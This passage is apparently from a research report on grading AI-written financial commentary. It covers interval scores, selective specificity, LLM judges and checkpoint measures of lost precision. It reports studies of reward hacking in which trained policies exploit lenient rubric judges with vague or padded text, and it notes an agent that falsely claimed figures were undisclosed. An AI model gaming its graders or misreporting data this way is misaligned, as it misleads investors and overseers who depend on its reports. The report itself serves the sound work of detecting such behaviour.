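A check that tested only whether an answer included the true figure would pass "0% to 20%" and fail "6.5%", although "6.5%" is far more useful. The interval score ranks "6.5%" higher. It also gives "6.5%" and "5% to 8%" the same score, so it penalizes a small error in an exact figure as much as a fairly wide range.

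The interval score is "proper", which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster giving an 80% range raises its lower end by 0.1 points. This always reduces the penalty for width by 0.1, but adds a penalty of 1 if the true value lies below the range. The change improves the expected score only while the chance of that is under 10%. The same argument applies at the upper end, so the best range leaves a 10% chance of a miss on each side. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, prove the general result for a logarithmic version of the score.

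The rule also gives a sensible answer for most reported figures. Northmere's policy has at most a 10% chance of getting revenue, operating margin or yearly growth wrong, so the true value has at most a 10% chance of being above the stated one and at most a 10% chance of being below it. The best range therefore has zero width, and the policy should state the exact figure. For organic growth, the chance of error is 35%, so the risk on at least one side exceeds 10% and the policy would score better with a range. A range would honestly reflect what the policy knows, but for a reported figure, checking the calculation would serve the reader better.

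### Words and scales that the score does not handle

"Solid growth" has no endpoints, so the grader cannot calculate an interval score for it. If the grader adds nothing to the total for such phrases, they in effect score zero, the same as a correct exact figure. Training would then favor a policy that writes "solid" everywhere. The designers could prevent this by scoring a missing range as though the policy had given a very wide one. With a default range of −20% to 30%, "solid growth" would receive a 50-point penalty.

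They could instead define the words, for example by treating "solid" as 2% to 6%. The policy might then learn to use the words whose definitions are easiest to satisfy, and investors, who don't know the definitions, would be no better informed.

The score also depends on the unit. A revenue range of $400 million to $425 million adds a penalty of 25 when measured in millions, while a growth range of 2% to 5% adds 3, so revenue would dominate the total. Qin and Andriushchenko solve this by taking logarithms of the endpoints and the true value. The penalty for the revenue range is then about 0.06 in any currency unit, and the score remains proper. But logarithms require positive numbers, and growth rates and profits are sometimes negative. A grader for financial reports would need to scale those another way, such as dividing by a typical value.

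### Whether untrained models give narrow or wide ranges

If the reward depends only on whether a range contains the true figure, a model may learn to write ranges that are too wide. Models that haven't been trained on ranges nearly always make them too narrow.

Epstein and colleagues tested models' ranges with FermiEval, a set of estimation questions such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Each answer is a power of ten, and the models had to give a range with a 99% chance of containing it. On average, the ranges contained the answer about 65% of the time. Asking for more certainty made little difference. GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time when 90% certainty was requested, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. When the researchers widened GPT-4o mini's ranges to match the errors they had measured on separate questions, its interval score at the 99% level improved from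 237.6 to 109.0 (lower is better).

The models in FermiEval were small and are now old, but newer models also gave ranges that were too narrow in later tests. Qin and Andriushchenko collected 1,000 questions about quantities that became known between September 2025 and January 2026, about a quarter of them on business, finance and technology. They gave 11 models a search tool for earlier news articles and asked for 90% ranges. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with the true value inside its range 79.1% of the time, and DeepSeek v3.2 did worst, at 61.5%. Most models scored above 80% for values between 1 and 10 but below 65% for values over 100,000, which include most company revenues.

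The models in the same study could adjust to some extent, as all of them gave wider ranges when their estimates were less accurate. When the prompt didn't specify a level of certainty, GPT-5.4's hit rate fell from 75.3% to 68.2%, and its score on the logarithmic measure worsened from 7.32 to 11.44. Writers of financial commentary seldom say how certain a range is, so a model that imitates them would be working under the condition in which GPT-5.4 did worse.

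Estimates of existing facts can be even more overconfident than forecasts. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models for 95% ranges around health, personality and labour-market statistics, and the ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time. More reasoning widened the ranges but did not consistently make them more reliable. In *CausalDS* (2026), a test of data analysis that includes much newer models, GPT-6 Astra's 95% ranges contained the true effect 46% of the time. Across all 12 models in that test, 72% of the ranges that missed were centred roughly correctly but were too narrow.

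The one financial test among these studies is too small to settle anything. In *FinBench*, Ghosh and Devarakonda (2026) ask models for an 80% range for a share's return later the same day and mark it with the Winkler score. They call overly wide ranges "cowardice" and narrow ranges that miss "recklessness". Their pilot, which they treat as a check that the software works, covered 33 forecasts for three companies on a single day. They report hit rates of 81% to 83%, but these cannot be simple counts of hits, because some models made only three forecasts and could score 67% or 100% but nothing in between.

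Models' ranges start out too narrow, so a reward based only on whether they contain the true figure would probably improve them at first. Wider ranges after training are therefore weak evidence of evasion by themselves. They would become a problem if they contained the true figure more often than intended, for instance if a model's "80% ranges" were right 99% of the time. This applies mainly to forecasts, since none of these tests involved ranges for figures that a model could copy from a filing.

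Qin and Andriushchenko suggest using the interval score as a training reward but have not tried it. The closest evidence comes from *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), in which models trained with several proper scores gave better probabilities than the original model on 965 held-out questions. Those models forecast the chance of an event, so it is not yet known whether the method works as well for ranges.

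### Backing off claim by claim

Some researchers make text less specific on purpose, and a grader would have to track the same things they measure. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called compositional selective specificity, which splits a finished draft into claims and writes a coarser version of each one. A scoring program estimates whether the evidence supports each version. The method keeps the original claim if it has enough support, uses the coarser version if only that one does, and drops the claim if neither does. If the evidence shows that two parties signed an agreement in Geneva but not when, the edited text keeps Geneva and leaves out the year.

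Huang and colleagues give each original claim a weight of 1, each coarser version 0.6 and each omission 0. They then calculate four measures:

- support precision = supported claims kept ÷ claims kept
- retained specificity = total weight of the claims kept ÷ number of original claims
- supported specificity = total weight of the supported claims kept ÷ number of original claims
- utility = (total weight of the supported claims kept − number of unsupported claims kept) ÷ number of original claims

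For the vague Northmere commentary, retained specificity depends on how a grader treats the two phrases that stand in for figures. If the grader accepts both as supported coarser versions, retained specificity is (3 + 0.6 + 0.6) ÷ 5 = 0.84. If the grader treats them as omissions, retained specificity falls to 0.6. Precision is 1.0 in both cases.

Huang and colleagues applied the method to 11,705 claims that GPT-5.4 wrote in response to 2,280 factual prompts, and compared the method with simpler policies.

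| Policy | Claims kept | Support precision | Retained specificity | Supported specificity | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 11,705 | 0.923 | 1.000 | 0.923 | 0.846 |
| Keep or reject whole answers | 7,365 | 0.983 | 0.629 | 0.618 | 0.607 |
| Delete doubtful claims | 10,823 | 0.988 | 0.925 | 0.913 | 0.902 |
| Back off, with fixed thresholds | 10,948 | 0.993 | 0.863 | 0.858 | 0.852 |
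| Back off, with thresholds tuned on other prompts | 11,085 | 0.987 | 0.938 | 0.926 | 0.913 |

The tuned version cut the number of unsupported claims from about 900 to about 150 and kept 93.8% of the specificity. The fixed thresholds were better on precision alone, by 0.7 percentage points, but judging from the counts, they made roughly 2,100 claims coarser, compared with about 260 for the tuned version.

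The counts also imply that most of the improvement came from deleting claims. The tuned version left about as many claims in their original form as the policy that only deleted, and its advantage over that policy came from the 260 or so coarser claims it added. Even a selector with perfect knowledge of the evidence could have fixed only about 250 of the 900 unsupported claims by making them coarser, because the coarser versions of the rest were also unsupported.

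These measures suit an editor working on a fixed draft, but using the utility formula as a training reward could encourage the vagueness it was meant to control. A safe phrase that always counted as a supported coarser claim would score 0.6. This has the same effect as rewarding "I don't know" with 0.6, and it raises the threshold for stating an exact figure to 0.8. Northmere's policy would then stop stating exact figures for both organic growth and the debt ratio.

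Huang and colleagues warn that backing off could make weak systems look trustworthy "through vagueness alone", so they recommend publishing support precision, retained specificity and supported specificity together.

### Measuring the information that remains

A fixed weight of 0.6 treats "grew by about 3%" and "grew" as equally good substitutes for 3.1%. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, avoid this by estimating how much each claim narrows down its subject:

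information = 1 − log(number of things the claim fits) ÷ log(number of things of that kind)

Replacing a specific claim with a broader one can keep most of its information. For example, the public database Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. By this measure, "born in London" carries 0.39 units of information and "born in England" carries 0.28. Replacing "born in London" with "born in England" therefore keeps about 70% of the information, while deleting the claim keeps none.

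The formula would give vague financial claims low scores. If 50 out of 5,000 listed companies had organic growth of 3.1% and 3,500 had positive growth, the exact figure would score 0.54 units and "organic growth was positive" only 0.04. Like the interval score, the formula can't score a claim that growth was "solid", because nobody can count the companies that fit that description.

Goren and colleagues call their method Selective Abstraction. A model writes an answer, splits it into claims and states its confidence in each. For every claim below a chosen confidence threshold, it writes a series of less and less specific versions and keeps the most specific one that clears the threshold. The researchers measure the result in two ways:

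- risk = 1 − (correct claims ÷ claims in the text)
- retained information = total information in the edited text ÷ total information in the original

Across five models, the method had a lower average risk than deleting doubtful claims when both kept the same amount of information. The reduction averaged 20.7% on biographies and 13.2% on general factual prompts.

A high threshold can leave very little detail. In one demonstration, a model forecast social media in 2035, with named platforms, augmented-reality glasses and brain-computer interfaces. At a threshold of 95, all that remained was "Users will meet online, where they will interact with software systems created by technology", which almost no outcome could make false.

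To find out whether less specific answers were still useful, Goren and colleagues gave language-model judges 100 pairs of original and edited answers without saying which was which. The judges preferred the edited answer in 58 pairs and the original in 21, and called the other 21 ties. The results depended heavily on which model had written the answer. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model whose biographies were mostly wrong, the edited version won 18 of 20 comparisons and lost none. For GPT-5.2, it won three and lost 12, often because the two versions were about equally correct and the original contained more information.

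A policy that reads its figures from a filing is probably closer to GPT-5.2, since it gets most of them right and has more to lose by being vague. For Northmere, Selective Abstraction relies on the model's own confidence, so an unsure policy would state organic growth vaguely even though it can be calculated from the filing. Huang and colleagues' method relies instead on what the evidence supports, so it would keep the 3.1% if its scorer could do the calculation.

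## Why an LLM judge can keep rewarding vague prose

A numeric check doesn't cover phrases like "organic growth was solid", so only the judge can penalize them. But in training experiments, cheap judges passed more and more text that did not meet their rubrics. Most of those rubrics also encouraged models to write more, so a judge's errors and a rubric's wording can push the model being trained in opposite directions.

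### How a rubric becomes a score

A typical judge gives a short explanation and a true-or-false verdict for each criterion in a rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI calculate the reward in the usual way, as points earned divided by points available. An answer can also earn points for avoiding something unwanted.

Suppose Northmere's operating margin falls to 13.7% in the fourth quarter because steel has become more expensive. The rubric gives 5 points for stating that the margin fell to 13.7%, 3 for giving the reason and 2 for avoiding unsupported claims. The policy writes that "margins came under pressure as steel costs rose". A strict judge gives no points for the first criterion, so the reward is 0.5. A judge that accepts "came under pressure" as close enough gives 1.0, the same reward it would give a commentary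 that states the figure.

A judge's instructions can make it more likely to credit vague prose. Mahmoud and colleagues tell their judges to fail a criterion if any part of it is missing, except in lists that begin with "such as", "for example" or "including", where one item is enough. Under that rule, a commentary that covered only the margin would pass the criterion "covers the main measures, including operating margin, organic growth and net debt". The default prompt in *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for grading with rubrics, allows an answer to satisfy a criterion implicitly, for example through context or tone. A judge that credits "margins came under pressure" may therefore be following its instructions.

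### How a judge's errors grow during training

Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether LLM judges stay reliable when a model is trained on their scores. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, with GRPO on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate and costs more to run. Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but training did not use their grades. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of this panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on about 92% in both fields.

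The researchers then looked at the criteria that the policy had just learned to satisfy, meaning those that the training judge now passed but had failed 25 training steps earlier:

exploitation rate = weight of new passes that all three panel models reject ÷ weight of all new passes

If a judge newly passes ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited GPT-4o-mini similarly in medicine, so a more capable policy did not solve the problem.

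The 65% is the share of new passes that were undeserved, not the share of the policy's total score. The rate would also rise if the policy ran out of real improvements to make, but the later gains do seem to have been undeserved. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by the middle of training and then slipped to 0.36, while the training judge's score kept rising. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with rubrics written by doctors, the policy lost a quarter of its earlier gain.

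Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same pattern when training other models. GPT-4o-mini's score for an 8-billion-parameter medical model climbed to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then fell. GPT-4o-mini erred almost entirely towards leniency, failing at most 3.1% of the criteria that the stronger judge passed. Yang and colleagues say they, like practitioners, trained against the weaker judge because the stronger one costs 20 times as much. The two studies are not fully independent, since both come partly or wholly from Scale AI and use GPT-4o-mini and related sets of rubrics.

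### Three ways a vague sentence passes

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge passed a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. Language models then sorted these cases by type of mistake. The table gives each type's share and an invented example for Northmere.

| Mistake | Share | Criterion | Sentence a judge might wrongly pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit: part of a criterion counts as all of it | 36.0% | "States that operating margin fell to 13.7% and that steel costs caused the fall" | "Higher steel costs weighed on profitability" |
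| Inferred content: something implied counts as stated | 34.6% | "States that operating margin fell to 13.7%" | "Margins came under pressure" |
| Matching by topic: a related statement counts as the exact one | 29.4% | "States that net debt was 2.4 times adjusted earnings" | "The company kept a disciplined approach to its balance sheet" |

Most of the partial-credit errors came from criteria that joined two requirements with "and". *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a similar case in which a judge passed a table row because it included the market, the study period and the main conclusion, although required fields were missing. A financial criterion that requires both a figure and its cause is open to the same error, because a model can easily write about the cause without giving the figure.

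The mix of mistakes hardly changed during training or between the two fields. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. A better judge would therefore probably pass fewer vague sentences about Northmere, but it would pass them for the same reasons.

A test in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) suggests that mentioning the right topic is not enough to raise a rubric reward. Before any training, the researchers edited a model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without analysing it added 7.3 points, while naming only the topic lowered the reward by 0.4. Removing the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9 points, slightly less than the change of about one point from a harmless paraphrase. "A disciplined approach" might therefore add little to the reward, but a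 sentence that names "net debt" and "adjusted earnings" without giving the ratio could add more. Leaving out the ratio might also barely lower the reward, because a long rubric gives each criterion only a small share of the points, and meeting easier criteria can make up the loss.

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, call this kind of exploitation "linguistic reward hacking". One form they describe is repeating a rubric's keywords without doing the work those keywords refer to. They present the category as their own synthesis of other research, not an established finding.

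### What the judge can see

A judge might also pass vague text because, without the source material, it cannot tell whether the vagueness is justified. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and answered that they did not contain enough information to tell. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

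A more expensive judge did not make up for the missing source. Kumar and colleagues asked three models, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, whether 1,100 claims were supported. Each model's score was the average of the share of unsupported claims it caught and the share of supported claims it accepted, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source documents and between 77.5% and 79.5% with them.

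These judges could also be too strict. When Kumar and colleagues asked judges to mark errors in an answer without seeing its source, the judges marked 73% to 80% of the text in answers that had no errors. A judge that looks for errors may therefore be far stricter than one that checks whether an answer covers a topic. But neither can tell from the commentary alone that "solid" stands in for 3.1%.

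Even with the source, the judge would have to detect what the commentary leaves out. The answer about building costs contradicted its source, but "organic growth was solid" arguably does not contradict a filing that gives 3.1%. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge given only the source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, caught nearly as many errors as it did with the full source, though with slightly more false alarms. Checking a 10-K this way would take little compute, but the search starts from the answer's claims, so it may never retrieve the note on debt if the commentary doesn't mention debt.

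A list of the correct figures might help more. On questions with only one right answer, Kumar and colleagues raised a judge's score from 64.5% to 91.9% by giving it the answers. For news summaries, adding one good summary to the source article led the judge to reject correct sentences that the example did not cover, and it lost 82% of the precision it had gained from the article. Northmere's organic growth has one right value, but there are many good ways to write a commentary, so an example commentary would be a riskier guide than a list of figures.

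Kumar and colleagues also let models revise their answers using a judge's comments. On a test of instruction following, comments from a judge that had not seen the instructions reduced the share of requirements met from 84% to 70%, while telling the model to revise without comments raised it to 87%. On factual questions, comments from a judge without the source reduced correct answers from 77% to 73%, about the same as revision without comments. No model was trained in these experiments, so they show only that acting on an uninformed judge's comments can make answers worse.

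### A judge that was usually too strict

*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) appears to give a direct example of the problem in Korean fire-safety law. GPT-4o judged answers by comparing them with official ones from the National Fire Agency, and two of the researchers checked its verdicts. According to the paper, GPT-4o frequently passed generic answers that lacked necessary names, such as the Ministry of National Defense, while the human evaluators marked them down for imprecision.

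The paper's numbers give little support for "frequently". The judge passed an answer that humans rejected in only 0.9% of all cases, or about 3% of the answers humans judged wrong. It failed an answer that humans accepted in another 10.8% of cases, or about 15% of the answers they judged right. The paper's one example of a wrongly passed answer is confusing. A user asked when a military building with no recorded approval date needs its first inspection. The official answer said to ask the Ministry of National Defense about the date, while the model suggested checking the rules or asking the fire authorities. The explanation beside the example calls the model's advice sound and criticises the judge for insisting on the ministry's name, but that would be a reason for the judge to fail the answer, not pass it.

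The judge's strictness matters more for financial writing. Chae and colleagues found that the judge tended to mark down answers that gave more detail than a short official answer. If a reference commentary on Northmere left out the debt ratio, a judge like this might penalise a policy for including it.

### Rubrics that make answers longer

Mahmoud and colleagues also found strong pressure against saying too little. They sorted 12,956 criteria by what the judge must look for. Criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Nearly half of the total weight went to specific statements, such as an exact medical explanation.

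Training against such rubrics made answers longer. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more factual claims, including more incorrect ones. By the panel's standards, the share of criteria requiring specific statements that the policy met also rose, from 21.1% to 33.7%. Easier criteria improved more, with mentions of a required topic rising from 35.0% to 58.4% and safety disclaimers from 25.6% to 60.4%.

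The trained policy's longer answers were not better overall. The panel models preferred them on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but without it they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers scored about one point higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but almost three points lower for conciseness.

A long answer can also obscure the point. Late in Yang and colleagues' science training, every answer from the policy trained on the full rubric ran to the length limit, and its answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a medical model wrote four times as much after training, but its score on separate criteria written by doctors fell from 54.1 to 26.0. One of its answers advised calling an ambulance only after more than 2,000 characters. A policy could similarly place Northmere's debt ratio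 deep in a long answer.

### Which wording favours exact figures

Whether the rubric or the judge's errors matter more depends partly on what each criterion requires. Suppose the numeric check rewards factual precision and carries the same weight as the judge. Leaving out organic growth, which the policy gets right 65% of the time, and the debt ratio, which it gets right 50% of the time, would then raise Northmere's numeric score by 0.147. Let *q* be the chance that the judge wrongly passes a vague phrase where the rubric requires a figure.

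| What the two criteria ask for | Their share of the rubric | Expected credit, full commentary | Expected credit, vague commentary | When the full commentary scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A discussion of organic growth and debt | 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 | Never |
| A figure for each, with no value given | 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 × *q* | If *q* is below 0.27 |
| The correct figures, 3.1% and 2.4 times | 20% | 0.115 | 0.20 × *q* | Never |
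| The correct figures, 3.1% and 2.4 times | 40% | 0.23 | 0.40 × *q* | If *q* is below 0.21 |

With the first wording, even a perfect judge should pass "organic growth was solid", so the numeric check decides the result and favours the vague commentary. The second wording strongly encourages stating figures but also rewards invented ones, since the judge doesn't have the right values. The third discourages invented figures, but at 20% of the rubric it gives too weak an incentive to state any, because a wrong figure loses points with both the numeric check and the judge. Doubling its share fixes that if the judge is accurate enough.

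GPT-4o-mini may not be a reliable judge. On answers from an untrained model, it wrongly passed criteria in 10.3% of all its medical verdicts and 19.8% of all its science verdicts. These totals include verdicts on criteria the answers did meet, so its error rate on unmet criteria must be higher. Training rewards a policy for using phrases that raise that rate.

More demanding criteria can also make it harder to earn credit just by naming things. The science criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* require results such as a threshold energy derived from a given formula, and 195 of 300 edits that only named an item left the reward unchanged. A criterion that specifies 3.1% is similar, since an answer can't satisfy it just by repeating the term "organic growth".

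### A warning sign that needs no judge

Running three frontier models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that uses only the policy's own probabilities. They call it the self-internalization gap. At each checkpoint, they give the policy the rubric along with the question and let it write ten answers. They then calculate how likely the policy is to write those same answers with the rubric and without it:

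gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

If a typical token has a probability of 0.8 with the rubric and 0.5 without it, the gap is log(0.5 ÷ 0.8) = −0.47. As the policy learns to write what the rubric requires without seeing it, the gap should move towards zero.

In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training judge's own score did not show this change, because it kept rising until the end of training or very close to it.

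For financial commentary, the gap would be a useful sign that a judge has become too easy to satisfy, but it cannot reveal a weak rubric. In the runs with the stronger judge, the gap kept narrowing to the end, even though the panel preferred the original medical model's answers when judging without a rubric. If "solid growth" satisfies the rubric, the policy can write that phrase whether or not it is given the rubric, and the gap won't show a problem.

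A single missing figure may also barely affect the average. Suppose "3.1%" takes up three tokens in a 400-token commentary, and the policy gives each a probability of 0.98 with the rubric and 0.02 without it. Those three tokens would change the average by only about 0.03. Calculating the gap for just the figures might work better, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test that.

### How far this applies to finance

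LLM judges often agree with financial experts about as well as the experts agree with each other. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), a test of AI-written financial research, three LLM judges and three analysts with about ten years' experience graded 4,052 items. Agreement averaged 84.8% between a judge and an analyst and 81.1% between two analysts. In *ICBCBench* (2026), another test of financial reports, judges agreed with experts in 72.9% of comparisons between two reports, which was also more often than the experts agreed with one another.

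Clear criteria also help an LLM judge agree with experts. In *FrontierFinance*, a structured rubric raised the correlation between their scores from 0.204 to 0.627. *Fin-RATE* reports 89% to 90% agreement with human grades on questions about SEC filings, although it combines several judges using weights chosen to match those grades as closely as possible.

All of these tests measured judges on text from models that had not trained against them. GPT-4o-mini's 82.9% agreement in medicine also looked reasonable at first, but by the end of training most of the new credit it gave was undeserved. The financial judges may be better, but their agreement with experts doesn't show how accurate they would remain as a policy learns which phrases they pass.

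The same kinds of mistake seem likely to occur in financial commentary, since they were very similar in medicine and science and have little to do with either subject. Their effect on the model being trained is harder to predict. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on ordinary rubrics lowered a separate measure of how well answers met the user's needs by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Financial commentary is partly like science and partly like writing, because it needs both exact results and readable prose.

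## Detecting lost precision in a trained model

If a hybrid grader doesn't penalise missing figures, its reward can keep rising while a model's reports become vaguer. Developers therefore need measurements that weren't used in training. The exploitation rate and the self-internalization gap can indicate that a judge has become too lenient, but neither counts figures. Supported specificity is closer to what developers need, but Huang and colleagues designed it for editing a finished draft, and a trained model writes a new draft each time.

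### Comparing checkpoints on the same filings

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. To see what has changed, they can set aside some filings that training never uses and have each checkpoint write several reports on each one, with the same prompt, length limit and sampling settings. The comparison should start with the model as it was before any fine-tuning, because in Meta's experiment on factual answers, much of the detail disappeared before reinforcement learning began. A program, with some help from a language model to find vague phrases, can then calculate these measures:

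| Measure | How to calculate it | How it misleads on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Exact figures per 1,000 words | Count figures stated without a range or a word such as "about", ignoring dates and page numbers | Rises when a report adds easy totals or wrong figures |
| Coverage | Required figures stated correctly ÷ required figures | Rises when a model guesses more, and depends on who wrote the list |
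| Share of ranges | Ranges ÷ all figures, with forecasts counted separately | Falls when "solid" replaces "2% to 5%" |
| Relative width of ranges | Width ÷ a typical value for that kind of figure | Ignores figures that the report leaves out or describes in words |
| Share of derived figures | Figures the writer had to calculate ÷ all figures | Rises when a report drops copied figures, even if it calculates nothing new |
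| Hedging words per 1,000 words | Count words such as "may", "around" and "likely" | Misses confident but empty phrases, and rises with justified caution |

The vague Northmere commentary contains no hedging words. "A disciplined approach to its balance sheet" sounds certain, so a hedge count would be zero for both the vague version and the precise one. It would help to count sentences that discuss a required figure without giving a number.

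Accounting researchers have already measured the density of specific details in text. Practitioners had long criticised the risk-factor sections of 10-K filings as boilerplate, so Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, built an algorithm to measure how specific those sections are. It counts items such as names, places, dates, percentages and sums of money.

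A financial report has no obvious correct density of claims, and density varies between models, so a model's own earlier checkpoint is a better baseline than another model. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents write 1,440 memos on 30 companies, with a target of 900 to 1,200 words per memo. The average number of claims per memo ranged from 48.4 for the DeepSeek agent to 63.2 for Codex, OpenAI's agent.

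One of the Codex memos also shows why measuring density requires checking accuracy. In a section on Home Depot's latest quarter, it gives total sales of $39.7 billion and building-materials sales of $52.8 billion. They cannot both be quarterly figures, but a simple count of figures would include both. The same memo gives gross margins of 32.8% and 33.1% for the two years and marks the change as "Not disclosed", although subtracting one from the other gives 0.3 percentage points. Tracking derived figures would catch such omissions.

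Models can differ in information density even when their reports have much the same basic form. In *FinReportBench*, Tang, Tan and colleagues (2026) had nine models write reports for 244 research tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, and a judge marked each report against 35 criteria. The models differed by only 4.6 points on the basic frame of a report, but by 13.4 points on information density. The gap on information density was the second largest, after the 31.1 points for keeping traces of the generation process out of the report.

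*FinReportBench* compares different models, so it cannot show whether training made any of them vaguer. Its judge marks each criterion as pass, partial or fail instead of counting figures, so a page full of headline totals might earn a pass for density. Instructions alone can also change the results. When Tang and colleagues gave five models a set of writing and review rules based on earlier failures, the average score for the part of the rubric that includes density rose by 13.83 points. Developers who change the prompt between checkpoints could easily mistake its effect for an effect of training.

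### How precision rises while coverage falls

Suppose that four successive checkpoints write 100-word commentaries on Northmere and differ only in their choice of figures. The model gets no better at reading the filing, so its chance of getting each figure right stays the same as in the earlier calculations.

| Checkpoint | Figures in the commentary | Exact figures per 1,000 words | Share derived | Expected precision | Expected coverage |
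|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All five | 50 | 80% | 0.796 | 0.796 |
| 2 | All except the debt ratio | 40 | 75% | 0.870 | 0.696 |
| 3 | Revenue, operating margin and yearly growth | 30 | 67% | 0.943 | 0.566 |
| 4 | The same three, plus five copied totals | 80 | 25% | 0.966 | 0.566 |

A developer who tracked only precision would see the model improve at every checkpoint. One who also tracked density would notice a problem at checkpoints 2 and 3, but at checkpoint 4 the reports would look more detailed than ever. Coverage shows that the commentary still lacks organic growth and the debt ratio, and the share of derived figures shows that copied totals have taken their place.

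Precision can also rise simply because reports get shorter. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) finds that models tend to add more speculative details as their answers get longer, which leads to more errors.

The share of reports containing an error has the same weakness, because a model can lower it by making fewer claims. Official filings contradicted only 1.17% to 1.77% of the claims that Luo and colleagues checked, but 37% to 41% of memos contained at least one contradicted claim. If errors were independent, a memo with *n* claims and an error rate of *p* would contain at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1.5%, halving the number of claims from 50 to 25 would lower that probability from 53% to 31%.

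A report can also make an omission look honest by falsely stating that a figure was not disclosed. Codex made 132 such statements, about a third of all its contradicted claims. The Home Depot memo states in three sections that comparable sales growth was not disclosed, although the company's earnings release gave an increase of 0.8%. This is not evidence of evasion through training, because Luo and colleagues did not train the agents, and the prompt had told them to say when information was unavailable. A coverage measure should still count such figures as missing. Luo and colleagues' checker could detect the false statements because they were explicit claims, but it would have had nothing to check if the memo had left out comparable sales.

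### Why judges miss what a text leaves out

The best evidence on whether LLM judges detect omissions comes from medicine. Some doctors use AI systems that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. In three published audits, omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of the errors in these notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge can find the omissions when it reads both the transcript and the note.

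The dataset has 500 pairs of notes, each a clean note and a copy with one error. In 298 pairs the error is a missing fact, and in the other 202 it is something added or altered. The main results use 495 pairs, including 293 with omissions. Judges were scored on paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the judge gives the flawed note a lower score than the clean one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 0.5.

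Eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The designs varied in whether the instructions mentioned completeness, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it judged once or eight times. The judge the researchers use in production scored 0.518 on omissions. Two of the designs showed the same difference when rerun with a model from another family.

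In practice, a judge sees one note without a clean copy to compare it with. Under these conditions, the best of the eight designs flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of clean ones, which is no better than chance. Two designs that gave yes-or-no verdicts on completeness flagged more than 40% of the flawed notes, but also 32% of the clean ones.

Fox and colleagues tried changing the wording, criteria, answer format and number of votes, and had an automatic optimiser rewrite the prompt. These changes mostly made the judge flag more or fewer notes of both kinds. The researchers' explanation is that an added error gives the judge text to examine, while an omission does not. This may be a weakness of models more than of reviewing in general. In a separate study they cite, physicians checking AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a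 third of each.

Judges did much better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. Fox and colleagues tested two detectors that work this way:

| Detector | How it works | Flawed notes found | False alarms | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | One model lists the facts without seeing the note, another grades their importance, and a judge marks each as present or absent. The program flags the note if a critical fact is missing. | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
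| Single prompt | One model, with room to reason, lists and checks the facts in a single call. A score below 10 out of 10 raises a flag. | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |

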